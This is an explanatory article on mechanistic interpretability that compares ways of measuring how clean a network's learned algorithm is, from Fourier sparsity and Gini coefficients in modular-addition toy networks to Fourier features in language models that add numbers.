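# Measuring how clean a neural network's learned solution is

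## What a clean solution is: the modular addition network

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to recover the algorithm a trained neural network carries out by examining the network's internals. A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training sets through small corrections over many examples. Nobody writes the algorithm, and for most networks nobody can work it out after training. The main exceptions are toy networks, which researchers train from scratch on one narrow task. The best-studied toy network adds two numbers, and it has learned what this field would call a clean solution, meaning a computation that a short, accurate description explains almost all of.

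Researchers have several measures of how clean a solution is. The modular addition network is useful for calibrating them because its algorithm is known.

### The task and the network

Modular addition means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number P. Adding hours on a clock face is modular addition with P = 12. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a meeting that starts at 10, lasts 3 hours and ends at 1.

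Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to do addition modulo P = 113. A transformer is the kind of network behind today's language models, though this one is very small. Its input has three tokens: a, b and an equals sign. An embedding turns each token into a list of 128 numbers. Four attention heads then carry information from the positions of a and b to the position of the equals sign, each taking a weighted average whose weights depend on the tokens. The result goes to a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with 512 neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum, or zero if it is negative. A last set of weights converts the neurons' outputs into 113 scores, called logits, one for each possible answer.

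The network turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The cross-entropy loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability on the correct answer, averaged over examples. Guessing evenly among 113 answers gives a loss of ln 113, or about 4.73. The finished network's loss on pairs not used in training was 0.00000024.

There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. Nanda and colleagues trained on 30% of them, about 3,830, for 40,000 epochs (passes through the training data), and tested on the rest. They used weight decay with a strength of 1, which steadily shrinks all weights towards zero unless fitting the training data keeps them large. Under these conditions the network shows grokking, which Power and colleagues first reported in 2022. It fits its training pairs early, fails on the others for thousands of epochs, and then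 rather suddenly gets them right.

A circuit is a part of the network's computation that a researcher claims carries out one behaviour. Researchers test such claims by ablation, which means replacing some of the network's activity with an uninformative value, such as zero or an average, and measuring the loss. When Nanda and colleagues set the attention heads' output to zero, the loss rose to 24.3, far worse than guessing. Their network also has a direct path that bypasses the MLP. Setting that path to zero left accuracy unchanged and raised the loss only to 0.00000091. Replacing it with its average gave 0.00000073, so even in this easy case the loss depends slightly on the replacement value. Nanda and colleagues concluded that they could ignore the bypass.

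### The algorithm, step by step

The network turns numbers into angles and adds the angles. For a whole-number frequency k, let w = 2πk/P, so that a wave of frequency k completes k cycles as a number runs from 0 to P.

The embedding first represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b by cos(wb) and sin(wb). The attention and MLP layers then combine these according to the school identities for the sum of two angles:

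cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, the output weights score every candidate answer c:

score(c) = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc) = cos(w(a+b−c))

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c equals a + b up to a multiple of P.

In the clock example, P = 12 and k = 1, so each hour is 30 degrees. Ten o'clock is 300 degrees, with cosine 0.5 and sine −0.866. Three hours is 90 degrees, with cosine 0 and sine 1. The first identity gives 0.5 × 0 − (−0.866) × 1 = 0.866, and the second gives −0.866 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. These are the cosine and sine of 30 degrees, which is one o'clock. The candidate c = 1 scores 0.866 × 0.866 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1. Its neighbours 12 and 2 each score 0.866, and 7, directly opposite 1 on the dial, scores −1.

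With one frequency, the right answer always scores highest, but at P = 113 the margin is small. The right answer scores 1 and the next two score 0.998. The network widens this margin by adding several waves that all peak at the right answer and partly cancel elsewhere. The network that Nanda and colleagues examined uses five key frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The table gives each wave's score for the right answer and for the answers that miss it by 8 and by 16.

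| Frequency k | Right answer | Off by 8 | Off by 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
| Sum | 5 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

(Nanda and colleagues print −0.56 for the last wave at 16, apparently an error.) The trained network weights its waves slightly unequally, so its actual sums differ somewhat.

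The network can work with only five of the 56 available frequencies because a small number is enough to separate the right answer from the wrong ones. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) proved that a number of randomly chosen frequencies proportional to the logarithm of P gives a comfortable gap between them. They found the same slow growth in trained networks over a wide range of moduli. The random starting weights determine which frequencies a network uses. Four more networks that Nanda and colleagues trained with the same settings each had a different set of three or four key frequencies.

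Several parts of the network provide evidence that it works this way. The embedding has sizeable components at only six frequencies, five of which matter later in the computation. Ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of those five frequencies, reproduce the map from neurons to logits with an error below 0.55% of its size. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula in a single frequency explains over 85% of the neuron's variance. A weighted sum of five cosines explains 95% of the variance across more than 1.4 million logits.

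### How the network gets there

Nanda and colleagues divide the training run into three phases. Until about epoch 1,400, the network memorises the training pairs. Its loss on them collapses while its loss on unseen pairs stays high, and the five key frequencies play no part yet. During circuit formation, from 1,400 to about 9,400, the Fourier algorithm gradually takes over from the memorised answers, although the training and test losses stay flat. Nanda and colleagues tracked this change with two measures built from the key frequencies, restricted loss and excluded loss. During cleanup, from 9,400 to 14,000, the remains of the memorised solution disappear and the test loss drops. The weight norm (the overall size of the weights) falls sharply, and the Gini coefficient, a measure of how concentrated the network is on a few frequencies, rises.

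So test accuracy jumps after the network has built the algorithm. Nanda and colleagues suggest, in an explanation they label speculative, that weight decay favours the algorithm because it can reach the same training loss with smaller weights. A memorised solution has to grow with the number of training pairs, whereas the algorithm stays the same size. Their experiments fit this account. Without weight decay or another form of regularisation, the network never grokked, and when they trained on 60% of the pairs or more, it generalised without delay. The strength of the decay also matters. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, trained four-layer MLPs on addition modulo 97 and found the shortest delay at a weight decay of 0.001. At 0.002 the networks could not memorise the training pairs, and at 0.00001 they memorised them but did not generalise within 400,000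 steps.

Later studies place the boundaries between the phases differently. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also describes three stages, in a two-layer network without attention, but there the weights are still growing while the test loss falls steeply. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) places the origin of the algorithm earlier still. Its experiments used MLPs trained on data with so many wrong labels that they reached only 0.40% accuracy, yet an idealised network built from the wave phases in their weights reached 95.8%. *Where Grokking Happens* (2026) similarly reports that grokking in small transformers recodes a circuit that already exists, spread across the network. Because these studies differ in both timing and architecture, the epoch numbers from 2023 may not apply generally. In all of them, though, orderly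 structure and good test performance can arrive at different times. A measure of cleanliness therefore can't replace a measure of accuracy, because a network can score well on one and badly on the other.

### Weights, explanation and fit

"Clean" can describe the weights, the explanation that researchers give of them, or the fit between the two. These are easy to confuse because all three look good in the addition network. The history of that network's explanation shows why they need to be distinguished.

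The 2023 account described what goes into the MLP and what comes out, but not how the neurons compute one from the other. In the same year, Zhong and colleagues found that a network with fixed, uniform attention seems to use a different method, which they named Pizza. They called the angle-adding method Clock. In Pizza, the network averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles, and the score becomes |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c)). The first factor is a weakness because it is zero when the two points are opposite each other. On a clock face, for example, the average of 1 and 7 is the centre, which has no direction, and so is the average of 2 and 8. The network compensates by using several frequencies at once, since two numbers that are opposite at one frequency usually are not at another.

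Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) then supplied the missing explanation for Pizza networks in *Modular addition without black-boxes*. They interpret each neuron as adding one thin rectangle to the area under a curve, so that the neurons together approximate an integral whose value is the required cosine.

A year later Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, downloaded one Clock and one Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. They found nearly the same geometry in both, a disc of averaged points, where the two methods should have differed. After comparing 703 trained networks, they argued that the pure Clock does not arise in practice. If they are right, the description above of how the angles combine needs correcting, but the parts about the waves, the key frequencies and the final scoring would still hold. The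 weights in the downloaded files were the same as in 2023, so the fit changed only because the explanation did.

The measures in the coming sections divide along these lines, and they also differ in how much a researcher must supply before computing them.

| Measure | What it describes | What the researcher supplies first |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity in the Fourier basis; Gini coefficient | The weights | A basis, that is, a set of coordinates to look in |
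| Weight norm | The weights | Nothing |
| Compressibility of the weights | The weights | A code, and a tolerable loss of performance |
| Length of the explanation | The explanation | An explanation precise enough to measure |
| Share of the loss that a circuit explains | The fit | A circuit, and a way to ablate the rest |
| Completeness under ablation | The fit | A circuit, and a way to ablate parts of it |
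| Number of parts at equal performance | The explanation, with the fit held fixed | A choice of what counts as a part |

The third column is no obstacle for the addition network, because researchers know that Fourier waves are the right coordinates and which five to keep. Both are less obvious when the task changes slightly. In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) trained the same architecture with the same settings to multiply modulo 113 instead of adding. Earlier work had reported that such networks use all frequencies with no clear pattern. Nguyen also found no key frequencies in the ordinary Fourier basis, and none of the 512 neurons was tuned to a single frequency. Nguyen then relabelled each number by its discrete logarithm, the power to which a fixed base must be raised to give that number. Modulo 7 with base 3, for example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so multiplying 2 by 4 amounts to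 adding the exponents 2 and 4. With the numbers in this order, the same weights showed four key frequencies, and 496 of the 512 neurons were each tuned to one frequency.

The network was already clean, but the first measurement didn't show this because it used the wrong coordinates. Nguyen could find the right ones because mathematicians have long known how to turn multiplication modulo a prime into addition. There is usually no such theory for a pretrained network, one trained on broad data such as the text of the internet. It handles many tasks with the same weights, and no one has a list of its algorithms. Nanda and colleagues doubted whether their kind of analysis would scale to large models, or whether everything those models do has an explanation that people can understand. Researchers can still compute most of these measures on such a network once someone has picked a basis, a circuit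 or a code, but it is unclear whether the results mean the same thing when nobody knows the algorithm in advance.

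## Sparsity in the Fourier basis and the Gini coefficient

The addition network uses five of 56 possible waves, so an obvious way to score it is to measure how concentrated its weights are on a few frequencies. Researchers apply a Fourier transform to the weights, compute a norm for each frequency, and use a formula to turn the list of norms into one number. They carry out these steps differently, and some of their choices change the score considerably.

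### From the embedding to a spectrum

In the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, the embedding is a table with 128 rows and one column for each number from 0 to 112. Each row therefore has 113 values, which form a curve when plotted against those numbers. The Fourier transform rewrites that curve as a constant plus 56 waves of different frequencies. For frequency k, it multiplies the value at each number a by cos(2πka/113) and adds up the products, then does the same with the sine. The two sums, after scaling, are the amounts of cosine and sine at that frequency.

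Every frequency now has 128 such pairs, one for each row. The norm at frequency k is the square root of the sum of its 256 squared amounts. Frequencies above 56 are redundant because frequency 113 − k has the same norm as frequency k. For the weights that turn neurons into scores, Nanda and colleagues ran the transform along the 113 candidate answers and took the norm over the 512 neurons.

With the usual scaling, the squared norms and the constant term add up to the sum of all the squared weights in the table, so each squared norm, often called energy, is a share of that total. Plain norms don't add up to a fixed total.

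### From a spectrum to one number

The Gini coefficient comes from economics, where it measures the inequality of wealth. Sort the N norms from smallest to largest, call them c₁ to c_N, and let S be their sum. Then

Gini = 1 − 2 × Σᵢ (cᵢ / S) × (N − i + ½) / N

The result is 0 when all norms are equal and 1 − 1/N when a single frequency holds everything.

The inverse participation ratio is simpler:

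IPR = Σᵢ cᵢ⁴ / (Σᵢ cᵢ²)²

If m frequencies have equal norms and the rest have zero norm, the ratio equals 1/m, so its reciprocal works as an effective number of frequencies.

*Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (Hurley and Rickard, 2008) sets out six criteria for a good measure of sparsity and checks fifteen measures against them. Four of the criteria come from 1920 work on income inequality, and their names reflect that origin.

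| Criterion | Change to the list | Required effect on sparsity | Does the IPR comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood | Move some size from a large entry to a smaller one | Falls | No |
| Scaling | Multiply every entry by the same number | None | Yes |
| Rising Tide | Add the same amount to every entry | Falls | Yes |
| Cloning | Append a copy of the whole list | None | No, it halves |
| Bill Gates | Make one already large entry larger still | Rises | Yes |
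| Babies | Append a zero | Rises | No, it stays the same |

Of the fifteen measures, only the Gini coefficient met all six criteria. *Toward Unifying Group Fairness Evaluation from a Sparsity Perspective* (2025) lists the PQ Index, a newer measure, as also meeting all six. The criteria are not independent, since Hurley and Rickard proved that any measure satisfying Robin Hood, Scaling and Cloning also satisfies Bill Gates and Babies.

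The IPR's failure on Robin Hood is slight. Changing the list 0.3, 1, 2 to 0.31, 0.99, 2 should lower the score but raises it from 0.656 to 0.659. The failure disappears if the transfer is of energy instead of norm. The failure on Cloning matters more in practice. Listing all 112 frequencies, mirror images included, gives half the IPR of listing 56, but the same Gini coefficient.

The Babies property, that adding zeros increases sparsity, is of doubtful value here. Five equally strong frequencies give a Gini coefficient of 0.91 when there are 56 possible frequencies, but only 0.55 when there are 11, as in arithmetic modulo 23. The IPR is 0.2 in both cases. Gini values from networks with different moduli are therefore not directly comparable.

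The Gini coefficient is also more sensitive than the IPR when there are many frequencies, and less sensitive when there are few. Going from 56 equal frequencies to 28 raises the Gini coefficient from 0 to 0.5, but the IPR only from 0.018 to 0.036. When two frequencies are reduced to one, the IPR doubles from 0.5 to 1, while the Gini coefficient rises only from 0.96 to 0.98. Hurley and Rickard saw the same pattern in simulations and thought this a concern for anyone optimising the IPR, because it changes little until the list is already quite sparse.

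### A worked example

Suppose five of the 56 frequencies have norm 1 and the rest have norm 0. For a list with only two sizes, the Gini formula reduces to the large entries' share of the sum minus their share of the count. Here the Gini coefficient is 5/5 − 5/56, or about 0.91.

If the other 51 frequencies each have a background norm of 0.05, the total rises to 5 + 51 × 0.05 = 7.55, and the Gini coefficient falls to 5/7.55 − 5/56 = 0.57. On squared norms, each background entry is only 0.0025 and the total is 5.1275, so the five frequencies still hold 97.5% of the energy and the Gini coefficient is 5/5.1275 − 5/56 = 0.89.

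| Spectrum | Gini, norms | Gini, squared norms | IPR | Energy in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One frequency | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1 | 100% |
| Five equal frequencies | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.20 | 100% |
| The same five, background of 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.19 | 97.5% |
| All 56 equal | 0 | 0 | 0.018 | 8.9% |

The same weights can have a Gini coefficient of 0.57 or 0.89 depending on how it is calculated, so a reader comparing two networks could mistake a difference in method for a difference in cleanness. A Gini coefficient means little unless its author states whether it uses norms or squared norms, how many frequencies it includes, and whether the constant term is one of them. Both versions are valid, but squared norms are better for showing where most of the weights lie, while plain norms are better for checking whether anything is left over, because they count many faint leftovers more heavily.

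### What the toy networks show

Nanda and colleagues computed the Gini coefficient on plain norms, for both the embedding and the map from neurons to scores. The coefficient rises sharply during cleanup, after the network has built the algorithm, so it is a late signal. The worked example suggests this is because the coefficient can stay low, even with a working set of five waves, until weight decay removes the faint background.

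He and colleagues tracked the IPR instead, in a two-layer network trained to add modulo 23. They computed it separately for each neuron's Fourier coefficients and averaged over neurons. During memorisation, all the frequencies in a neuron grow, at different speeds. In the next stage, the leading frequency keeps growing while weight decay prunes the others. After about step 10,000, weight decay dominates and test accuracy rises slowly towards 100%.

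In this network, averaging over neurons gives a very different result from pooling them first. Each of the 512 neurons settles on one frequency, so the average IPR per neuron is close to 1. But together the neurons cover all 11 frequencies with similar magnitudes, so pooling them and taking a single norm at each frequency, as Nanda et al. did, would give a nearly flat spectrum and a Gini coefficient close to 0. He et al. also found that, for a fixed number of neurons, covering every frequency gives the widest gap between the right answer and the wrong ones. Using few frequencies therefore does not in itself indicate a better solution, at least for a small modulus and a wide network.

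A third convention is the share of energy in the five strongest frequencies. Manir and Rupa measured it in the embeddings of three networks that had learned addition modulo 97. The share was 98.5% for a one-layer transformer, and 74.7% and 75.6% for two MLPs. An even spread over frequencies 0 to 48 would give about 10%, so all three spectra are concentrated. Manir and Rupa suggest that attention pushes a network towards a sparser spectrum.

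The evidence for that is thin. It comes from one training run of each kind, and the transformer had a different optimiser and weight decay from the MLPs. One of the transformer's five strongest frequencies is also frequency 0, the constant term, which is the same for every number and so can't help tell them apart. The cut-off at five is also a problem, because a network that used eight equal waves and nothing else would score 62.5%, worse than either MLP, even though its spectrum would be perfectly tidy.

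Eight frequencies is a realistic number. In *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, Rangamani (2025) trained recurrent networks, which read their input one token at a time and carry a running state, on addition modulo 113. The networks used between six and eight frequencies, depending on the run. In the network Rangamani examined most closely, the same six appeared in the embedding, the running state and the output weights.

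Not all six were necessary. Deleting any one of them from the output weights left accuracy at 99.4% or higher. Rangamani then deleted them cumulatively. Accuracy was still 100% with two gone, but fell to 87.3% with three, 28.3% with four, and chance with all six. The spectrum shows how many waves are present, which can be more than the network needs to get the answers right.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers*, Li (2024) trained transformers with the same dimensions as Nanda's but restricted most weights to −1 and +1 (binary) or to −1, 0 and +1 (ternary), hoping that they would learn a discrete, more readable method. A few key frequencies still stood out in the binary network's embedding, but over visible noise, and single-frequency formulas explained its neurons less well than those of an ordinary network. The ternary network fell between the binary and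 ordinary networks. Its spectrum was cleaner than the binary network's, but its loss was higher, about 0.03 against 0.01.

Li judged the noise from plots and gave no Gini coefficient, so the size of the effect is hard to compare with other results. Li kept the embedding and output layers at full precision because training failed when they were binary too. Although the key frequencies were visible, Li could not say for certain which algorithm the networks had learned.

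### Why multiplication needs a different measure

In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) extended these measurements from addition to other operations modulo 97. They defined two new measures that each treat cosines and sines separately.

Fourier Frequency Density is the fraction of sine and cosine components whose norm exceeds half the largest norm of the same type. Five key frequencies out of 48, each with a cosine and a sine component, give 10/96, or about 0.10. A background of 0.05 has no effect because it is far below the threshold of one half.

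The Fourier Coefficient Ratio measures how balanced the cosine and sine components are at each frequency. It divides the smaller of their two norms by the larger, then averages the results over all frequencies. The ratio is 1 if the two norms are equal at every frequency and 0 if every frequency has only a cosine or only a sine component. The average counts every frequency equally, however small its norms, so for an addition network most of the ratio comes from frequencies that the network does not use.

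As a network learns addition, the density of its embedding falls and the ratio stays high. When it learns multiplication, the density stays at 1.0 and the ratio falls. Furuta and colleagues concluded that multiplication uses all frequencies, with a bias towards cosines, but they did not try to work out the algorithm.

The discrete logarithm, which revealed four key frequencies in Nguyen's multiplication network, probably explains both observations. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 run through the numbers in the order 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5. The simplest wave along that order, +1, −1, +1, −1, +1, −1, has a single frequency. In ordinary order from 0 to 6, with the value 0 assigned to the number 0, it becomes 0, 1, 1, −1, 1, −1, −1. The Fourier transform of this list has the same norm, √7, at each of the three available frequencies, so the reordering lowers the Gini coefficient from 0.67 to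 0.

The list also has opposite values at a and 7 − a, so it contains sines and no cosines. For any prime modulus, a wave along the discrete logarithm spreads evenly over all the ordinary frequencies. It contains only cosines if it completes an even number of cycles and only sines if the number is odd. A network that relied mainly on waves with an even number of cycles would show the density of 1 and the bias towards cosines that Furuta and colleagues saw. On this reading, the ratio falls because the network's solution is sparse in waves along the discrete logarithm but not in the ordinary Fourier basis.

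Some polynomials mix the patterns. For ab + b, which involves both a product and a sum, density and ratio fall together. For powers of a sum, such as (a + b)³, the embedding behaves as it does for addition. Furuta and colleagues take a fall in either measure or both, depending on the operation, as a sign that the network is generalising. This is useful for monitoring training on a task one already understands, but it is a weak test of cleanliness, because a researcher who does not know which measure should fall can point to whichever one did.

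### Equal spectra, different algorithms

Even in the right basis, a sparse spectrum does not identify the algorithm a network has learned. The networks behind the Clock and the Pizza both have sparse Fourier spectra, but they use different algorithms.

Zhong and colleagues trained both networks on addition modulo 59. To check for Fourier structure, they defined a measure called circularity. They took the four directions in which the embedding varies most, calculated the share of each direction's variance that the best single frequency accounts for, and averaged the four shares. Both networks scored about 99.8%. Since circularity couldn't distinguish the networks, Zhong and colleagues introduced two other measures based on what the networks do with their waves.

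The first measure, gradient symmetricity, compares how nudging the embedding of a changes a score with how nudging the embedding of b changes it. Pizza begins by averaging the two embeddings, so the effects should match. Clock multiplies the embeddings, so the effects should in general differ. The measure is the average cosine similarity between the two gradients over 100 random choices of a, b and c. It was 99.37% for the Pizza network and 33.36% for the Clock network.

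Distance irrelevance uses only the scores of correct answers. Under Pizza, these scores include the factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, so pairs with the same difference a − b should get similar scores. Zhong and colleagues computed the standard deviation of the correct scores within each group of equal difference, averaged it over the groups, and divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. Values near 0 suggest Pizza and values near 1 suggest Clock. The two networks scored 0.17 and 0.85.

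When Zhong and colleagues kept one circle of the Pizza network's embedding at a time, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores and the Clock formula about 75%. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues dispute that the two networks differ this much. But whether the networks use two algorithms or two variants of one, the sparsity of the embedding spectrum could not have settled the question, because the spectrum shows which frequencies the embedding uses but not how the network combines them.

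Sparsity in the embedding can even mislead about which frequencies the network relies on. The Pizza network's embedding contains six circles, but the network relies almost entirely on three of them. Those three alone reach 99.7% accuracy according to one of the paper's figures and 91.4% according to another, while the other three alone reach 16.7%. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the other three are left over from earlier in training, when they compensated for weaknesses in the main three. The little-used sixth frequency in Nanda's embedding is a similar case.

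Most of the accurate networks in this study fell below its 99.5% threshold for circularity. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers passed, as did between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others had embeddings that formed lines or three-dimensional curves. Some of the low scores may come from how circularity is measured. If two frequencies have similar norms, the directions of greatest variance can mix them, and a mixed direction scores badly on circularity even when the spectrum as a whole is sparse. For example, the strongest direction in the embedding of Rangamani's recurrent network mixes frequencies 47 and 29.

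### The basis comes first

Fourier waves are the right coordinates for modular addition because of a mathematical property of addition, and other tasks have other coordinates. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained small networks to compose the elements of a group, a set of operations in which doing one after another always has the same effect as a single operation in the set. Their main example is the group of all 120 ways to reorder five objects. The network receives two reorderings and has to name the one equivalent to performing both.

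The natural basis here comes from irreducible representations. A representation assigns a square matrix to every element so that multiplying matrices corresponds to composing elements, and it is irreducible if it cannot be split into smaller representations. For addition modulo P, the irreducible representations other than the trivial one consist of 2 × 2 rotation matrices. The entries of these matrices are cosines and sines, so Fourier waves are a special case. The reorderings of five objects have seven irreducible representations, with matrices from 1 × 1 to 6 × 6.

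In this basis the network looks very clean. Two representations account for essentially all of each input embedding. One, with 4 × 4 matrices, accounts for 93%, and the other, which records only whether a reordering is even or odd, accounts for 7%. Together they span 17 of the 120 dimensions. They also account for about 94% of the output weights, and deleting the remaining 6% lowered the loss by 12%, which suggests that the deleted part was noise. Across 50 random starts, the network varied in which representations it learned and how many.

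The conventions from the worked example are harder to choose here because the seven representations span between 1 and 36 dimensions each, so even a completely random embedding would give them very unequal shares. Anyone computing a Gini coefficient has to decide whether to use seven entries, one per representation, or 120, one per dimension, and has to correct for size if they use seven.

Chughtai and colleagues could find this structure because mathematicians had already catalogued the group's representations. Without a catalogue, one might derive a basis from the weights by taking the directions in which a matrix is strongest. In Rangamani's network this gave the right number of directions, 12, two for each of the six frequencies. Each pair of directions in the output weights belonged to one frequency, but the embedding's directions mixed the frequencies, so someone who did not already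 suspect waves would have had trouble recognising them.

A high score in a basis chosen beforehand is evidence of structure, but a low score may only mean that the basis was wrong, as with multiplication.

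## Fourier sparsity in language models that do arithmetic

Pretrained language models can add, so addition is the most direct test of whether Fourier sparsity means the same thing in them as in a toy network. Unlike the toy network's task, ordinary addition has no modulus, so a model has to get the size of the answer right as well as its remainders.

### Taking the spectrum of a language model

Language models read text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and many have a separate token for every whole number up to some limit, which is 520 for OpenAI's GPT-2 and 999 for Meta's Llama 3. Researchers put the embeddings of these tokens in numerical order and compute their spectrum as they do for a toy network. They can do the same with hidden states, the lists of values that one layer passes to the next. They mostly look for peaks in the spectrum instead of computing a Gini coefficient.

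Waves in language models are easier to describe by their period, the number of steps in one cycle. In the toy network with P = 113, the wave with frequency 14 has a period of 113/14, or about 8.07, which has no special significance outside that modulus. The peaks in language models lie at periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which fit the decimal system. A wave of period 2 separates even numbers from odd ones, and the value of a wave of period 10 depends only on the last digit.

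Arithmetic modulo 113 involves exactly 113 numbers, but for a language model the researcher has to choose how many numbers to analyse, and that choice can change the result. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found a peak at period 2 when they analysed 360 numbers in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. The peak vanished with 361 numbers because 361 is odd, so none of the available frequencies has a period of exactly 2 and the energy spreads to nearby frequencies. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore treated the spectrum as preliminary and relied on interventions to show that the periodic pattern affects the model's answers.

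### Size and remainders in GPT-2

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, to add pairs of numbers up to 260. It answered 99.74% of unseen problems correctly. The Fourier transform of its number embeddings has peaks at periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10.

Zhou and colleagues multiplied the output of every attention and MLP module by the model's final weights to see how each module changes the scores of the possible answers. On the problem 15 + 93, the MLP in layer 33 raised the scores of all even numbers, while the attention module in layer 40 added mainly waves of periods 5 and 10 to the scores. Many of the MLPs also favoured numbers close to 108, the right answer. Zhou and colleagues concluded that the model combines a rough estimate of the answer's size,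 made of long waves, with remainders made of short waves.

An ablation tested this by changing the modules' outputs just enough to remove either the long waves (periods above about 10) or the short waves from the scores.

| Waves removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 99.7% |
| Long | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The MLPs evidently do most of the estimating, and attention does most of the remainder calculation. The errors fit this division. With long waves removed from the MLPs, the model was off by 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. With short waves removed from attention, it was off by less than 6.

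In the toy networks, the signal outside the main components was mostly noise. In GPT-2-XL, however, the part outside the sharp peaks encodes the size of the answer. This part makes the model score as less sparse, because even a straight line, the simplest way to represent size, contains some of every frequency.

Zhou and colleagues also trained the same architecture on addition from random starting weights. It reached 94.44% accuracy, with answers often off by one, and had no Fourier peaks in its embeddings or its modules' outputs. GPT-2-small, with 124 million parameters, reached 53.95% from random weights. With fixed pretrained embeddings, it reached 100% in all five runs. The periodic embeddings that GPT-2 learns from text are therefore useful for addition, although training on addition alone did not produce them.

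This is the reverse of the toy case, where the narrow task produced the waves. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) finds a likely reason in how models split numbers into tokens. In its experiments, transformers with 300 million parameters were trained from scratch on addition. When numbers had up to nine digits, they were split into tokens of three digits each, so every token of the answer was a sum modulo 1,000, apart from a possible carry. These networks developed sharp peaks and clear remainders. When numbers had up to three digits, each fit in a single token and the task contained no modulus. The peaks then varied with the training method and the random start. The number base also mattered, as networks trained in base 15 learned remainders for 3, 5 and 15, while networks trained in base 16 had peaks at arbitrary frequencies.

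### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark put size and remainders into one formula. They model the hidden state for a number a as

h(a) ≈ C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

The list has nine entries, one for the line and two for each circle, and C is a matrix fit by regression. A line combined with a circle gives a helix, like the thread of a screw. The periods 2, 5 and 10 come from the spectrum, and 100 was chosen partly because people count in tens.

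The circles with short periods separate neighbouring numbers. The numbers 47 and 48 are 180 degrees apart on the circle of period 2 and 36 degrees apart on the circle of period 10, but only 3.6 degrees apart on the circle of period 100. The numbers 47 and 57 coincide on all three short-period circles, so only the line and the circle of period 100 distinguish them. This fits GPT-J's mistakes, since over 70% of its wrong numerical answers are off by exactly 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that answers 10 too low were no more common when the problem required a carry, which suggests that forgotten carries don't explain these errors.

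Fitting a formula to the hidden states does not show that the model uses it, so the researchers also intervened on those states. They gave GPT-J an addition problem with the wrong first number and replaced the hidden state for that number with the one from the correct problem. They measured how much the score of the correct answer rose, then repeated the test with approximations of the correct state. The table gives the largest rise at any layer. The third column is a strong general-purpose baseline, which approximates the state using the nine directions in which the states vary most.

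| Task | Actual state | Nine main directions | Helix |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 |

For addition, the helix recovers 86% of the effect. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone does not explain the result. For the last three tasks, the helix does worse than the baseline, which suggests that the hidden states hold other information about numbers that these tasks need.

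Kantamneni and Tegmark also traced the calculation through the model. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of a and b to the last token. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and later layers turn it into scores. When they replaced the inputs of the most important neurons with fitted wave formulas, the model performed about 75% as well as it did with the real inputs.

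They call this the Clock method, but they could not isolate the step that combines the angles, which distinguishes Clock from Pizza. They also found weaker evidence for a helix of the sum in Llama 3.1 8B, the most accurate of the three models they studied, and they think this model likely uses a modified method. A good fit to Clock waves doesn't rule out Pizza either, because in artificial data from *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), Clock waves explained 81% of the variance in pure Pizza scores.

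### Peaks without a calculation

Fu and colleagues found Fourier peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, and in an older type of word embedding that can't do arithmetic. The same peaks appear in counts of how often each number occurs in text, presumably because people write round numbers more often. Because the peaks can appear without any arithmetic, a peak alone is not evidence that a model is calculating.

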